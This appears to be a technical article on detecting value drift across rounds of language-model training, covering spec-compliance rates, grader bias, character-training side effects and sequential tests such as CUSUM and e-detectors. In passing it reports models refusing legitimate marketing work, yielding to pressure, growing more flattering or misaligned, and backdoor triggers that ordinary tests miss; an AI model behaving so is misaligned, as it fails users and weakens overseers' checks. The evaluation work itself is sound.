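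| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

If we treat the prompts as independent samples, the 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking is more than seven standard errors, far too large to be noise. The 2-point fall from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is another matter:

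$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{596} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{596}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The fall is about one standard error, and two equally compliant models would differ by at least that much nearly 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result neither shows a decline nor rules one out.

A paired comparison could be more precise, since both models answered the same prompts. A two-point drop is a net loss of about 12 prompts. Under the test for changed marks described earlier, that loss would be significant only if the two models' verdicts differed on no more than about 37 prompts, and the overall rates don't show how many differed. However, several prompts often test the same clause, so the true error may be larger than the formula gives.

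The overall rate also gives every prompt the same weight, 0.17 points, whether it concerns a haiku or a user in danger. Guo and Wolfe therefore warn readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously. A team needs separate limits for rules that allow no exceptions. It also needs more prompts on whatever the latest round was likely to affect, because with fewer than three prompts per clause on average, it can detect a broad decline but seldom tell which clause is responsible. OpenAI's prompts mostly describe simple, everyday situations in text, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave under deliberate attack.

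### Testing more than general good behaviour

A model can comply with much of a specification it has never encountered, because most developers want honesty and care. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a strong Qwen model answered a sample of 240 multiple-choice questions about a constitution, a document describing a model's intended values and character. The model answered 94.2% correctly without seeing the constitution and 98.3% with the constitution in its prompt.

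The researchers take these scores as evidence that the constitution, rather than personal taste, determines the correct answers. But the scores also mean that general good sense is enough to answer nearly all the questions. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to the document, although a falling score would still be a warning.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model by clear rules with guiding it by good judgement, which is hard to test with a short question. For the model's system card, Anthropic picked 40 areas where the constitution's guidance is specific enough to differ from what a generally well-behaved model would do. An investigator model then held about 25 conversations on each area, 1,000 in total, designed to force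 a choice between following the constitution and doing what a generally well-behaved model would do.

The grader was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It scored every conversation on 15 dimensions, such as honesty and harm avoidance, from −3 (a clear violation of the constitution's intent) to +3 (complete alignment). Mythos Preview scored higher than three earlier Claude models on eight dimensions, including the constitution's overall spirit, and was statistically tied with the next-best model on the other seven.

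In its worst conversations, the model failed in opposite ways, which an average can hide. In some, it was too cautious and refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. In others, it gave in to persistent pressure, for example by continuing a harmful answer that the investigator had started for it.

The scale also makes drift harder to track because a score of 0 can mean either that the answer was competent but unremarkable or that the conversation never touched on the dimension. Suppose half the conversations with one checkpoint raise a question of honesty and average +2, while the rest score 0, giving an overall average of +1. If the investigator raises honesty in only 40% of its conversations with the next checkpoint, the average falls to +0.8, even if the model is just as honest. This could easily happen because the investigator adapts to each model's replies. Averaging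 only the conversations in which the dimension applied would prevent this false drop.

In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model adheres to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates that model as closer to the constitution than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, based on about 3,200 investigations per model with Mythos 5 as the judge. Anthropic describes these scores as useful mainly for comparing models. The Opus 5 evaluation differs from the Mythos Preview evaluation in its scenarios, scale and judge, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how far Claude moved between April and July.

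### When the document changes

Developers expect to revise a specification. OpenAI updates the Model Spec in response to public criticism, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind the text. An older model can therefore score lower for breaking a rule written after it was trained. Guo and Wolfe say that some of the rise in the compliance rates they report is expected for this reason. OpenAI calls the effect small, but neither post gives a figure.

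A team can measure the effect by scoring both the old and the new model under both versions of the text. Here is an invented example:

| | Old text | New text | Effect of the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 74% | −6 |
| New model | 83% | 85% | +2 |
| Effect of the new model | +3 | +11 | |

If the team scored each model only under the text in force at its release, compliance would appear to rise by 5 points, from 80% to 85%. If it scored both models under the new text, as OpenAI did, the rise would be 11 points, and under the old text it would be 3. These last two figures differ because the team trained the new model to follow rules that didn't exist when it trained the old one.

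To split the 5-point total into a model part and a document part, write $s(M, T)$ for the compliance of model $M$ under text $T$. Changing the model first and the text second gives

$$\underbrace{s(M_{\text{new}}, T_{\text{old}}) - s(M_{\text{old}}, T_{\text{old}})}_{+3} + \underbrace{s(M_{\text{new}}, T_{\text{new}}) - s(M_{\text{new}}, T_{\text{old}})}_{+2} = 5$$

Changing the text first gives −6 for the document and +11 for the model, which also makes 5. Neither order is more correct, so a reasonable summary is the average of the two:

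$$\text{model part} = \frac{3 + 11}{2} = 7, \qquad \text{document part} = \frac{2 - 6}{2} = -2$$

The four scores are more informative than the averages, though the averages are convenient for a summary. The old-text scores show whether the model still does what the developer originally wanted, and the new-text scores show whether it meets the current standard.

Filling in the table takes little work if the team has stored the models' answers, because the grader can mark the same answers under each version of the specification. It should re-mark all of them, including answers about unchanged clauses, because a grader given the whole document, as OpenAI's is, may mark answers about one clause differently after an edit to another. For entirely new clauses, the team has to write new prompts and run the old model on them, and it should report those results separately.

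Keeping the old text also guards against mistaking a change in the specification for a change in the model. OpenAI says it adjusts either the behaviour or the document when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec. Changing the document makes sense if the rule was badly written, but it can restore compliance without any change in the model.

Suppose a specification forbids flattery, and over ten rounds flattering answers rise from 5% to 25%. The developer then decides the rule was too strict and forbids only "excessive" flattery, which the grader finds in 5% of answers. Compliance with the current specification is 95%, the same as at the start, but compliance with the original has fallen to 75%. A team that wants to measure drift should therefore keep the first version of the specification, for the same reason it keeps the original model.

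### When the grader changes

The same table works for a new grader, with old and new graders in place of the old and new texts. Regrading the original model's stored answers, as described in the previous section, removes a bias that affects both models equally. Having both graders mark both models also reveals whether they agree about the change:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 85% | 83% |
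| $M_{10}$ | 87% | 78% |

The old grader's scores show a 2-point improvement and the new grader's a 5-point decline. The average, a decline of 1.5 points, would be a poor summary because it is far from both results. The two graders' scores differ by 2 points on $M_0$ but by 9 on $M_{10}$, which suggests that training changed something that one of them scores incorrectly. A 9-point gap on 640 prompts means that their verdicts differ on at least 58 of $M_{10}$'s answers, and people should read those before deciding whether the model got worse.

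If the text and the grader both change, there are eight combinations to score. It is simpler to change one, measure its effect, and then change the other.

Keeping the same grader avoids this work but doesn't ensure that its grades are accurate. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the models in OpenAI's comparison and got the highest score itself. That may be a coincidence, but OpenAI's checks used hypothetical answers, so they could not show whether the grader scores its own answers too highly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same model family. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

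Anthropic tested for one form of this bias by having Claude models grade transcripts that were labelled as written by either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts with the Claude label. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used to grade Mythos Preview, favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

This is reassuring about labels, but all the transcripts came from the same small model, so the test could not detect a grader that favours answers because they follow its own way of reasoning, a risk Anthropic acknowledges. Having people mark a sample of answers from each checkpoint would be a more direct check. This check matters most when the grader also selects the training data, since even a slight bias can then add up.

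### What compliance scores miss

A compliance rate doesn't change when a model switches from one acceptable answer to another. Suppose a specification allows a model to respond to questions about abortion by either summarising the main arguments or declining to discuss the subject. If the original model summarises them 90% of the time and the tenth checkpoint 30% of the time, both comply fully, but users would notice a large difference. OpenAI's cut-off also hides smaller changes, since a model whose ratings slip from 7 to 6 keeps the same compliance rate. A team can detect that drop if it stores the ratings themselves.

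The rate also can't detect changes in behaviour that the document doesn't cover, and training on one document can cause many such changes. *Side Effects of Character Training* (ICML 2026) measured them by scoring models against constitutions they weren't trained on.

The researchers used 11 constitutions, each a list of 10 to 15 statements describing one trait. Some traits were desirable, such as goodness and lovingness, others were stylistic, such as humour and sarcasm, and one was deliberate misalignment. They took 11 versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on one constitution with the method from *Open Character Training* (2025). In that method, a stronger model given the constitution writes the preferred answers, the original model writes the rejected ones, and DPO trains on the pairs.

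The scoring followed *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another. Two models answer the same moral dilemma without seeing the constitution. A third, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, picks the answer that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. The final scores give more weight to judges that score well themselves. The judges included the trained models, the original model and three commercial models, and each run used 200 dilemmas.

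The results are differences from the original model on an Elo scale, similar to chess ratings. Judged against its own constitution, the average trained model gained 156 points, so its share of the judges' trust was about 2.5 times the original's. All 11 models improved on this measure, although the one trained on goodness gained only 15 points.

Scores on the other constitutions were less encouraging. The model trained on sarcasm gained 140 points on misalignment over the original, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Every model not trained on goodness scored lower on goodness than the original, even the one trained to be loving. The researchers suggest that the original Qwen model had already learned to be helpful, harmless and honest, so further training had little to add and could easily weaken those traits.

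Checkpoints from the loving model's training show that its lovingness rose during DPO while its goodness fell. A team that measured only compliance with the loving constitution would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in goodness.

The researchers could not have predicted all of this from prompting alone. When they put the sarcasm constitution into the original model's prompt, without any training, the link between sarcasm and misalignment didn't appear. Prompts can also hide the effects of training. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, so a team that tests only with its product's usual system prompt may miss a change in the underlying model.

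The exact figures should be treated with caution. The main experiment used one small model and one set of dilemmas, all about risks from AI, which are a poor way to bring out traits such as poeticism. The scoring method also assumes that a model that fits a constitution well is a good judge of it. *Side Effects of Character Training* concedes that this may be false for misalignment, where the result about sarcasm arose. But the basic finding is consistent with other work. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training models on a constitution meant to make them risk-averse also increased all the models' preference for immediate rewards, though most other effects were minor.

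A team can look for such side effects by scoring each checkpoint on traits its specification doesn't mention. The specification has no standard for those traits, so the team has to compare the scores with the original model's and decide whether any change matters. If one does, the specification probably needs a clause covering that trait.

### Publishing the results

Users and regulators can't run most of these tests themselves, so they depend on what developers publish. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes that developers report on every behaviour in their specifications. The system card would give a test result for each behaviour or explain why there is none. He points out that the card for GPT-5.3 Codex covers the destruction of data but includes no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

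Chan also wants regular results from real use after release, because tests can miss patterns of use such as very long conversations. Developers would publish an account of each serious violation, how they investigated it and what they changed. They would also describe their procedures, including the level of adherence they aim for, who is responsible for it, and which results could lead them to withdraw a model. The EU Code already requires companies to submit their specifications to the AI Office, but Chan thinks their duty to document adherence probably covers only behaviour related to the large-scale risks the Code addresses.

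He acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, and that even a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not be meaningful. On 596 independent prompts, that difference would be nearly three standard errors, so it would probably not be noise. It could still mean little if the remaining 2% contained the most dangerous failures.

Publishing adherence rates could also make specifications worse, because a developer under pressure to show high adherence might make a demanding rule vaguer or leave it out. Readers could spot this more easily if developers published each rate with the specification version, prompts and grader used to produce it, along with the new model's score under the previous version of the specification.

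## Testing after every round without inflating false alarms

A team that keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm. Tests can be repeated within a round or across rounds, and each kind of repetition needs its own correction. Within a round, the team may look at the results after every batch of answers and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Across rounds, it runs a new comparison for every checkpoint.

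Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups that did not really differ. They checked each study up to 100 times and stopped at the first result that passed an ordinary 5% test. This produced a false alarm in 37.6% of the studies, because the measured difference fluctuates as data come in and each check is another chance for it to pass the test. With a method designed for repeated checks, the rate was 2.2%.

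Such a method corrects only for repeated looks at the data within one comparison. If a team restarts it in each of ten rounds, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%.

### Evidence as a betting account

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and a team can check it as often as needed. The easiest kind to understand is a betting account.

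Suppose the hypothesis is that the latest round did not make compliance worse. The account starts at 1. The old and new checkpoints answer the same prompts, one prompt at a time, and before seeing each pair of marks the team stakes a share $\lambda$ of the account on the new checkpoint doing worse. After prompt $t$ the account holds

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times (1 + \lambda x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the mark changed for the worse, −1 if it changed for the better and 0 if it stayed the same. If the hypothesis is true, changes for the worse are no more common than changes for the better, so the account cannot grow on average. The team may adjust its stake in light of earlier results, but it has to fix each stake before seeing the result it is betting on.

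Ville's inequality limits how often such an account can grow large by luck. If the hypothesis is true,

$$\Pr(W_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the team therefore rejects the hypothesis when the account reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true and the team stops betting at that moment, its average final holding is still at most 1, so the account can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. In a more familiar case, someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money (van Meer and Koning, 2025, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*).

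Here is an account with a stake of 60%. The table leaves out prompts with unchanged marks, since they don't affect the balance.

| Changed mark | Direction | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worse | 1.60 |
| 2 | worse | 2.56 |
| 3 | better | 1.02 |
| 4 | worse | 1.64 |
| 5 | worse | 2.62 |
| 6 | worse | 4.19 |
| 7 | worse | 6.71 |
| 8 | worse | 10.74 |

Seven of the eight changes were for the worse. If the team had planned from the start to stop after exactly eight, this result would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test, because eight coin tosses give seven or more heads only 3.5% of the time. The account is still well short of 20 because a test that lets the team look after every answer requires stronger evidence. But the team can continue, and two more changes for the worse would bring the account to 27.5.

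The size of the stake matters a lot. In the earlier example with 640 prompts, 38 marks changed for the worse and 26 for the better. A 60% stake would have reduced the account to about 0.003, even though most of the bets won. The best fixed stake, about 19%, would have raised it to 3.1, which is still weak evidence. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so a team can split its money among several stakes and add up the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) does this over a continuous range of stakes and shows that the combined account grows nearly as fast as an account using the best stake in the range.

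The limit of 20 is valid only if the bets are fair or unfavourable when the hypothesis is true. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) monitored language-model agents step by step to predict which runs would fail. They had to estimate the betting odds from past runs, so the odds might not have been exactly fair. They therefore set their limit based on how high the measure had climbed in earlier successful runs.

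### A betting test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind for comparing two versions of a language model. A scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. If $P$ is the distribution of the baseline model's scores and $P'$ that of the new model's, the test chooses between

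$$H_0: D(P, P') \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: D(P, P') > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A small neural network $\phi$ places the bets. It trains on earlier batches of scores to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline model, and its output always stays between −½ and ½. For each new prompt, the account is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

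where $b$ is the score of the baseline model's answer and $b'$ that of the new model's.

The distance $D$ is the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network can produce. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \varepsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. The account therefore cannot grow on average while the new model is within tolerance, and Ville's inequality applies.

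In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on 50,000 unsafe answers, saving ten checkpoints along the way. They compared every checkpoint with its original model 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per comparison. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away. They report similar results for the other two models.

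The experiment measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. With only 24 comparisons per model, that means at most one false alarm each, so the experiment is a rough check on the mathematics. The detection rate is also weak evidence of how well the test detects slow drift, because training on tens of thousands of unsafe answers changes a model far more than the 1-point steps considered earlier.

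The experiments with a positive tolerance are closer to ordinary post-training. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code, and average toxicity rose in all five versions. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the original than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less.

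They justified their choice of tolerance by measuring the effect of a change they considered harmless. Using different sampling settings with the original model moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With that as the tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run. As expected, detections became rarer as they raised the tolerance towards a version's actual distance from the original.

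For one version, the test raised alarms in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%) at two of the tolerances that should have produced almost none. Richter and colleagues put the chance of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three alarms. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation. Alternatively, the estimated distance may have been too low, in which case some of the alarms were correct.

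They also tested translation, with a tolerance equal to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after only 100 samples. Aya translated much better, so the change it flagged was an improvement. A team that uses this test still has to look at the scores to tell whether a change is good or bad.

The tolerance is harder to interpret than a limit in percentage points. When Richter and colleagues estimated the distance between Llama 3 and two heavily altered checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as they added data and had not levelled off by the time they had used all of it. Two people who estimate the harmless distance from samples of different sizes could therefore set different tolerances. The test is also unsuited to detecting rare, isolated behaviours, such as misbehaviour set off by a hidden trigger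 phrase, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to elicit them.

A model can pass the test in every round and still drift far from $M_0$. Even if each checkpoint really is within $\varepsilon$ of the one before, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the tenth is within $10\varepsilon$ of $M_0$. To detect total drift from $M_0$ greater than $\varepsilon$, a team has to use $M_0$ as the test's baseline.

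### Detecting drift that starts late

A team can limit false alarms across a whole series of rounds by keeping one betting account open throughout, instead of dividing a 5% false-alarm allowance among separate tests. If no round makes the model worse, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many rounds there are. But the account loses most of its money over several good rounds. If the model then starts to get worse, the account has to recover those losses before it can reach 20 and trigger an alarm.

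CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from industrial quality control that avoids this problem. For a score that should not rise, such as the share of flattering answers, the team starts with $S_0 = 0$ and after each round calculates

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + d_k - a)$$

where $d_k$ is the latest step and $a$ is an allowance for small rises. The team raises an alarm when $S_k$ passes a chosen limit. For a score that should not fall, such as compliance, it reverses the sign of the step. A common choice for the allowance is half the rise per round that the team wants to catch.

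Because the sum never goes below zero, good rounds don't build up credit that could hide later damage. Suppose $M_j$ is the last checkpoint at which the sum was zero. Adding up the steps since then gives $s(M_k) - s(M_j)$, less one allowance per round. Any other starting point would give the same total or a smaller one, so

$$S_k = \max_{0 \le j \le k}\big[\,s(M_k) - s(M_j) - (k-j)\,a\,\big]$$

CUSUM therefore compares the current checkpoint with whichever earlier checkpoint gives the largest rise after subtracting the allowance. The next example uses true scores, an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 5 points.

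| Checkpoint | Flattering answers | Change from $M_0$ | $S_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 20% | – | 0 |
| $M_2$ | 16% | −4 | 0 |
| $M_4$ | 12% | −8 | 0 |
| $M_5$ | 14% | −6 | 1.5 |
| $M_6$ | 16% | −4 | 3.0 |
| $M_7$ | 18% | −2 | 4.5 |
| $M_8$ | 20% | 0 | 6.0 |

At $M_8$, a comparison with $M_0$ shows no change in flattery, and no single round has changed it by more than 2 points. CUSUM raises an alarm because flattery has risen 8 points since $M_4$. The team can also use CUSUM to estimate when the rise began and decide which rounds' data to inspect.

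With an allowance of zero, CUSUM becomes the rule from the medical-software simulations that compares each version with the best earlier one. A positive allowance makes CUSUM less sensitive to noise, but it can then miss slow, steady drift. In this example, flattery that rises by exactly 0.5 points per round will never set off the alarm, even after a total rise of 20 points over forty rounds. CUSUM therefore can't replace a direct comparison with $M_0$.

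### Setting the alarm limit

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. Engineers usually choose the limit by its average run length, the average number of rounds before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard tables and formulas assume that the errors in successive steps are independent.

That assumption fails when a team calculates steps from stored scores, because each score's error is added to one step and subtracted from the next. When the scores are equally precise, the errors in neighbouring steps have a correlation of −0.5. Most of the error then cancels when CUSUM adds the steps together, so its total is much less noisy than the standard tables are designed for. A limit from those tables will be too high, and the team may miss real drift.

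The team can instead find a suitable limit by simulation. It generates many series of scores for a model that never changes, with the same noise as the real evaluation, and calculates CUSUM for each. If it plans ten rounds and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over all of them, it picks the limit that CUSUM exceeds at some point in 5% of the simulated ten-round series.

A simulation also accounts for luck in choosing the earlier checkpoint, since the one that gives the largest rise often scored too low by chance. After an alarm, the team should retest that checkpoint and the current one on new prompts, as it would retest an apparent best checkpoint.

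### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine CUSUM with betting. Their method opens a new account with a balance of 1 at the start of every round and keeps the old ones running. The new accounts have no earlier losses to win back. If round $k$'s bets multiply every open account by $L_k$, the largest balance follows the rule

$$E_k = L_k \times \max(E_{k-1},\, 1)$$

with $E_0 = 0$. Taking logarithms turns this into a running sum with a floor at zero, much like ordinary CUSUM. In this invented series, the model improves for three rounds and then gets worse:

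| Round | $L_k$ | One account from the start | E-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.72 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.88 | 24 |

The single account has barely recovered its early losses by round 6, while the e-detector has passed 20. A second version adds the balances instead of taking the largest. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both versions use the same limit, because it is always at least as large as the largest balance and so never raises the alarm later than the first version does.

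Opening so many accounts weakens the guarantee. An alarm limit of $1/\alpha$ ensures an average of at least $1/\alpha$ rounds before a false alarm. A limit of 20 therefore ensures at least 20 rounds on average, but it does not keep the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5%. For a planned series of ten rounds, a limit of 200 keeps that chance to at most 5%. If nothing changes, the detector's average value when monitoring stops is at most the number of rounds, so it can reach 200 in at most 10/200, or 5%, of such series. More generally, Shin and colleagues show that a team can limit the chance of any false alarm by opening the accounts with smaller amounts that total no more than 1. The detector then reacts more slowly to changes that begin later.

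Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in every regular-season basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They looked for a change from an average of −1 or lower to one above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the limit so that a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

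This example suits model evaluation quite well, since value scores also have known limits and their noise may change from round to round. The method allows dependent observations, but every bet must be fair given everything the team already knows. Stored scores break this condition too. If $M_3$'s score was unusually low, the team can expect $M_4$ to score higher even if nothing has changed, so a bet on a rise is favourable. Collecting new answers from both models in each round solves the problem but requires one more evaluation.

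### Who has to prove what

Like the lenient rule for accepting a checkpoint, the tests so far raise an alarm only when there is enough evidence of drift. If there is no alarm, the model may be stable, or the team may have collected too little data. Patra and Jha likewise point out that in research generally, "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect". To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand how small is small enough, then test whether the effect is that small.

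For a checkpoint, this is the strict rule applied in both directions: the whole confidence interval has to lie inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points in either direction, four intervals lead to four different conclusions:

| 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −6.5 to +2.5 | No change detected, but a loss of twice the tolerance is still possible |
| −1.5 to +1.5 | No change detected, and any change is within tolerance |
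| −2.4 to −0.6 | The score fell, but by less than the tolerance |
| −8.0 to −3.5 | The score fell by more than the tolerance |

The first two would both appear in a report as "no significant change". In the third, a significant decline is compatible with acceptance.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one planned test. A team that tests repeatedly needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The team can also use two betting accounts, one betting against a fall of 3 points or more and one against a rise of 3 points or more. Once both have reached 20 times their starting stake, the team can conclude that the change is within tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of error.

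Who bears the burden of proof affects whether a developer has a reason to collect more data. If the evaluator has to prove drift, an evaluation with fewer prompts raises fewer alarms, and a careless test lets more checkpoints through. Requiring the developer to prove stability encourages them to collect more data, because a small evaluation leads to rejection.

Zhou and colleagues designed a test that classifies an update as improved, worsened or negligibly different only once the data support that verdict. It runs four betting accounts on the same data. For a 5% error rate, each account has to reach 40 instead of 20 because, whatever the true change is, a false rejection by either of two accounts could cause a wrong verdict. People provide the authoritative marks, while a language model judge predicts them and helps choose which answers people should check.

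In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, this took 23 to 159 human labels when the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when all their answers differed. The second case is closer to value testing, where answers are free text and two models seldom write the same one. The largest number came from the least accurate judge and a true improvement of 7 points, which is only 2 beyond the tolerance. Changes that close to the tolerance always take many labels to classify.

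Without a safeguard, having people check mainly the answers the judge is unsure about needed 6.5 times as many labels on average as the method Zhou and colleagues propose. People then rarely check answers the judge is confident about, so each one they do check has to count for many they don't. One confident mistake could wipe out the account unless all the stakes are tiny, and with tiny stakes the account grows slowly even if the judge never makes such a mistake. Zhou and colleagues' method checks an answer more often the more damage a mistake by the judge would do.

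Another approach uses disagreement between the two versions. DISCERN, from *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), labels only the inputs on which they disagree, and can approve an update with no labels if they disagree rarely enough, according to *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026). *Where Did the Update Go?* objects that a useful update is supposed to change the model's decisions, so few useful updates would qualify for approval without labels. It proposes that developers declare before training where they expect changes, then test for disagreement only outside that area. For a round meant to reduce refusals of harmless medical questions, the team would leave those questions out and check that the model's other answers had stayed the same.

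Demanding proof can also stop good updates. In an experiment from *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), further training raised average accuracy, but every proposed upgrade failed a test that required evidence of no decline on each part of the data, so the old model stayed in use. More data can reduce this problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes AI systems that repeatedly revise their own rules for analysing studies, with a validation test before each revision takes effect. The test rejected 17 valid revisions when it used 100,000 simulated datasets per scenario, but no clearly valid ones when it used 500,000. The later revisions needed the most data because each round received a smaller share of the permitted error than the one before.

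## Limiting total drift and total error across rounds

A team that retrains a model many times needs two separate limits. A drift budget limits how far the value score may move from the anchor model over all rounds. An error budget limits the probability that the team ever accepts a checkpoint it should have rejected.

A team can limit either total drift or total error without limiting the other. Suppose a team compares each checkpoint with the previous one, allows a loss of up to 2 points, and limits the chance of any wrong acceptance to 5% over ten rounds. With at least 95% probability, no accepted round lost more than 2 points, but the ten rounds together may have lost up to 20. Another team caps the total loss at 5 points from $M_0$, but its test passes 20% of the checkpoints that exceed the cap. If the team tests ten such checkpoints and the results are independent, it has an 89% chance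 of accepting at least one.

### Shares per round or one cap

Suppose compliance may fall at most 5 points below $M_0$ over ten rounds. The team could split that allowance equally, at 0.5 points per round. If compliance falls by no more than 0.5 points in any round, the total loss cannot exceed 5 points.

The team could also give early rounds larger shares. This suits loops like the gambling experiments, where most of the movement came in the first few rounds. If the shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first round gets 1.7 points and the tenth gets 0.17.

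The simplest option is to have no shares and check the 5-point cap directly against $M_0$ after every round. It is also the only one of the three that a team can enforce with an evaluation of ordinary size. Under the strict rule with a 95% confidence interval, the number of paired prompts needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{share of marks that change}}{(\text{permitted loss})^2}$$

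A model whose score hasn't changed then has an 80% chance of passing. As in the earlier examples, the table assumes that 10% of marks change between neighbouring checkpoints and 23% between $M_0$ and $M_{10}$.

| Drift budget | Permitted loss, round 1 | Permitted loss, round 10 | Prompts, round 1 | Prompts, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31,000 | 31,000 |
| Larger shares early | 1.7 | 0.17 | 2,700 | 270,000 |
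| One cap against $M_0$ | 5 | 5 | 310 | 740 |

With 640 prompts, an unchanged model would pass the strict test for a 0.5-point share of the drift budget only about 6% of the time, so almost every round would fail. The lenient rule would allow too much drift. A round that truly lost 2 points, four times its share, would still pass about 64% of the time, and ten such rounds would use four times the total budget.

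Shares also reject useful rounds. A checkpoint that loses 0.8 points fails its share even if earlier rounds gained 3 points, whereas the cap takes those gains into account.

A single cap lets one round use up the whole budget. The test also becomes harder to pass as the model approaches the cap. With 740 prompts, a checkpoint that is truly 3 points below $M_0$ is within the cap but passes only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes around 4,600 prompts. A team that expects to use most of its drift budget therefore needs a larger evaluation than one that expects to stay near $M_0$.

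Re-anchoring can also let total drift exceed the cap. If the team replaces the anchor three times and allows 5 points of drift from each anchor, including the original, the model can end up 20 points below the original. Keeping a wider permanent cap on drift from $M_0$ prevents this.

Sahoo and colleagues set a limit on their drift index that works like a single cap, but it limits changes in wording and format more than changes in values.

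### Separate caps for separate values

Each value needs its own running total and its own cap. If a 5-point cap applied to the average of ten values, one value could fall by 50 points while the other nine stayed the same.

The caps should also differ in size. A rise of 5 percentage points in flattery may be tolerable, but if a model gives dangerous advice in 0.4% of answers, the same rise would make such advice more than thirteen times as common. Contested values need caps on drift in both directions.

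Because a checkpoint must pass every test, adding tests makes good checkpoints fail more often but doesn't make a wrong acceptance more likely. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 90% requires a pass rate of about 99% on each test, which takes around 1,700 prompts per value instead of 740.

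Setting a cap means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for other improvements, so the people responsible for the specification should do it. Evaluators can tell them which caps are enforceable with the available data. The training team can explain how much a cap would reduce usefulness, but it should not be able to raise one after seeing the results.

### Splitting the probability of error

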